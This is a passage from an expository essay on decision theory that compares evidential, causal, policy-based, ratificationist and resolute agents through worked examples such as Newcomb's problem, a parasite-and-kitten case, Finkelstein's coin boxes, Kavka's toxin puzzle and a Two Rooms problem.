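Everitt and colleagues show how the two evidential versions differ with an example about a parasite that causes unpleasant symptoms and attracts its hosts to cats. An agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and she may later meet a kitten. Both evidential agents would refuse to stroke the kitten, because stroking it is a sign of infection. On the policy version, the agent counts this refusal as evidence from the start, concludes that she is probably healthy and doesn't pay the doctor. On the action version, she doesn't count it as evidence until she meets a kitten, so she pays for the test. A causalist also pays for the test, but she strokes the kitten.

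All three agents are consistent by construction. Everitt and colleagues work backwards from the end of the agent's life and admit only policies that prescribe the best action after every history. This is sophisticated choice, so it prevents the agent from adopting a plan she would abandon, but she may be unable to adopt the plan she would most like to follow.

Working backwards also prevents a kind of wishful planning. An evidentialist who evaluates policies might plan to do something very uncharacteristic if it rains, because having that policy would be evidence of a dry day. Everitt and colleagues point out that this act would not be best if it did rain, so the policy is inadmissible.

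The policy version can still assign the wrong values to the remaining policies. It conditions on the set of histories that fit a policy, and so treats a plan as a material conditional. Suppose the fruit grower is 99% likely to leave the fruit when she hears no warning, but only 50% likely to pick early when she hears one. Conditional on her following the forecast, the probability of a warning falls from 0.4 to 0.2 / 0.794, or about 0.25. Waiting then seems worth about $63,900, so she would turn down $60,000 for her crop today, although waiting is really worth $59,200.

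Both evidential agents also refuse free information in a version of Newcomb's problem where they may look into the opaque box first. An evidentialist knows that after looking she would take both boxes, whatever she saw. If the predictor foresees this with 99% accuracy, she expects $11,000 from looking and $990,000 from not looking. The causalist is indifferent, because she will take both boxes either way.

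### Policies that influence the prediction

A causalist favors taking one box if she evaluates a policy that was in place before the prediction and helped to cause it. If she can set her policy only when she reaches the boxes, the prediction is already fixed and taking both is still $1,000 better, so redescribing her act as a policy does not lead her to take one box.

Barnett's thesis *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, which is about the decision procedures that AI systems might use, defends a theory of this kind called policy-based causal decision theory. The theory keeps CDT's view that only causal dependence matters to a decision, but it treats predictions and simulations of the agent as depending on her policy. It therefore recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

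An agent who follows this theory would have no reason to pay for commitment in Newcomb's problem, since she already evaluates her options as if she were committing before the prediction. But she has to disregard some of what she later observes. When both boxes are transparent, she takes only the million and leaves the $1,000, even though she can see both. Barnett accepts that refusing to condition on observations is counterintuitive, but argues that it becomes a virtue when the agent needs to give other people reliable assurances.

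The refusal is harder to defend when the agent can see that she has nothing left to gain. Suppose a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks her for $100. If it lands heads, he pays her $10,000, but only if he expects she would have paid on tails. A policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so an agent who evaluates policies from before the toss hands over $100 after seeing tails. She may first hear of the game then, in which case she has no earlier plan or promise that could give her a reason to pay.

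Yudkowsky's Gloria reaches similar results without asking when her policy came into existence. In a decision-determined problem, Gloria makes the decision that earns the most for the type of person who makes it. People who take one box find a million dollars in it, so she takes one box. In Parfit's desert case, drivers rescue people who will pay, so she pays. If the problem is also time-invariant, she never has to pay to bind herself, and Yudkowsky's charge of reflective inconsistency doesn't apply to her.

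Gloria is hard to build because her description specifies which decision she picks but not how she works out what each type would earn. Everitt and colleagues noted that no one had yet explicitly formalised timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's attempt to supply such a procedure, or a related proposal called updateless decision theory.

It is also unclear whether Gloria always keeps to her plans. In Newcomb's Soda, she picks vanilla, because a random draw settled which soda she drank and her type of decision had no influence on it. When the bet on whether her ice cream matches her soda is added, she plans to bet on "mismatch" if she gives each soda a probability of 0.5, because this bet adds $25 to the value of a plan and a bet on "match" subtracts $25. After picking her ice cream, she has the same evidence as the causalist that it probably matches her soda. She must then either reverse her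 plan or place a bet on which she now expects to lose $15.

### When free information is unwelcome

An expected utility maximiser should never object to free information before an ordinary choice. The fruit grower's best option without a forecast is to leave the fruit, which is worth $51,200. With the forecast, she can expect $59,200. In general, if she may learn which of several propositions E is true before choosing an act B, then:

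Σ P(E) max U_E(B) ≥ max Σ P(E) U_E(B)

The left side is the expected value of choosing after she learns E, and the right side is the value of the best act she could choose without learning it. She can always choose that same act after learning E, so the left side cannot be smaller. The argument assumes that gathering the information is not itself evidence about the state of the world.

Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023), in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, examines what happens when this assumption fails. In his example, adapted from Patrick Maher, a psychologist called Finkelstein has put one coin in a black box and another in a white box. The agent may bet that the coin in the black box is heads up, winning 1 unit of utility if it is and losing 2 if it isn't. Before deciding whether to bet, she may look in the white box. Finkelstein predicted whether she would look, and he left the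 black box's coin heads up if he thought she would.

Suppose Finkelstein is 90% accurate, the agent considers herself equally likely to look or not, and what she sees in the white box never affects whether she bets. Her initial probability of heads is then 0.5. If she looks, it rises to 0.9 and she bets; if she doesn't, it falls to 0.1 and she declines.

An orthodox causalist refuses to look because she knows she would bet after looking, and with her present probabilities a bet is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. An evidentialist is willing to look because looking is good news about the coin. But if Finkelstein had instead left the coin tails up for people he expected to look, the evidentialist would refuse to look and the causalist would agree to. The table gives the value of looking and then the value of not looking in each case.

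| Evaluation | Looking is a sign of heads | Looking is a sign of tails |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.7, 0 | 0, 0.7 |
| Orthodox CDT | −0.5, 0 | 0, −0.5 |
| Causal value, supposing that she looks | 0.7, 0 | 0, −1.7 |
| Causal value, supposing that she doesn't look | −1.7, 0 | 0, 0.7 |

Only the last two rows matter for principled ratificationism, which forbids an agent from choosing any option that is not ratifiable. Looking is ratifiable in both cases, because it has the higher causal expected utility once the agent supposes that she looks.

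Dziurosz-Serafinowicz proves that looking always passes in problems of this kind. Suppose the agent is going to look, and let B be the act she would have chosen without looking. Using the probabilities she has on the supposition that she looks, she expects the best act after each observation to be worth at least as much as B, so looking is at least as good as not looking. This is the ordinary argument for free information, except that the agent takes the significance of looking into account from the start.

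The proof requires that the agent trust the beliefs she will form after looking, that looking not change what she can win, and that her later bet be no evidence about the coin. The last condition excludes Newcomb's problem with the option to look first. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz also assumes that not looking is no evidence about the coin. If the agent gives both looking and not looking some probability, this contradicts the premise that looking is evidence, because her present probability for heads is an average of her probabilities given each act. The proof works without this assumption, but his numerical examples rely on it.

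The theorem shows that looking is always permissible, but in both columns of the table, refusing to look is permissible too. Ratificationism makes looking mandatory only when the white box is informative enough. If the two coins always match and Finkelstein is 60% accurate, an agent who supposes she won't look gives heads a probability of 0.4. Looking would let her bet only when she was sure to win, which is worth 0.4 to her, so refusing is not ratifiable.

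Awkwardly, principled ratificationism permits no option in some other problems. In a case by Andy Egan, an agent can press a button that kills every psychopath. She would like a world without psychopaths and is confident that she isn't one, but she thinks that only a psychopath would press the button. Suppose pressing is worth 10 if she is not a psychopath and −100 if she is, and doing nothing is worth 0. If she supposes that she presses, she might be 90% sure that she is a psychopath, which gives pressing an expected value of −89. If she supposes that she does nothing, that probability might be 1%, which gives pressing an expected value of 8.9. Whichever option she settles on, the other looks better, so principled ratificationism permits neither.

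The Frustrater has the same structure. An agent who settles on a box expects the money to be in the other box, and an agent who settles on the envelope expects $50 in each box. Less strict forms of ratificationism rank the options that fail the test instead of forbidding them all. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz leaves open whether his result about free information also holds for these forms.

### Resolute choice on the same problems

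The revisions so far change how an agent evaluates her options. A resolute chooser can keep evaluating them the same way and stick to her plan. In Newcomb Insurance with a 99% accurate predictor, a resolute causalist who planned to take both boxes and bet "inaccurate" places that bet even though she now expects to lose $24 on it.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle shows what a resolute person might gain in return. A billionaire will pay somebody a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make her ill for a day. She will have the money before she is due to drink, so when the afternoon comes she will have no reason to drink. If she foresees this, she can't form the intention. A resolute person can form it, so she gets the million dollars, drinks the toxin and is ill for a day.

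In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, Spohn argues that a causalist can drink the toxin and take one box without giving up CDT. He uses reflexive decision models, which represent how an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause her acts. In Newcomb's problem, these states can influence the prediction as well as the act, much as Barnett's policies do. Spohn therefore tries to use CDT to justify the choices that a resolute causalist makes against its recommendations.

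Two Rooms shows how much depends on whether a revision changes the plan or only the agent's loyalty to it. Let the predictor be almost infallible:

| Agent | What she does | What she can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Orthodox causalist | chooses Room 1 | $35 |
| Plan-based causalist | enters Room 2 and takes a box | almost nothing |
| Resolute causalist with the same plan | enters Room 2 and takes a box | almost nothing |
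| Principled ratificationist | has no permissible option in Room 2 | depends on how she resolves her indecision |
| Evidentialist | enters Room 2 and takes the envelope | $40 |
| Policy-based causalist, or Gloria | enters Room 2 and takes the envelope | $40 |

Resolution makes no difference to the plan-based causalist because she is never tempted to abandon her plan. If she learns nothing about the prediction by entering the room, she still prefers the same box when she reaches it as she did at the door. She therefore takes it and is consistent in the standard sense.
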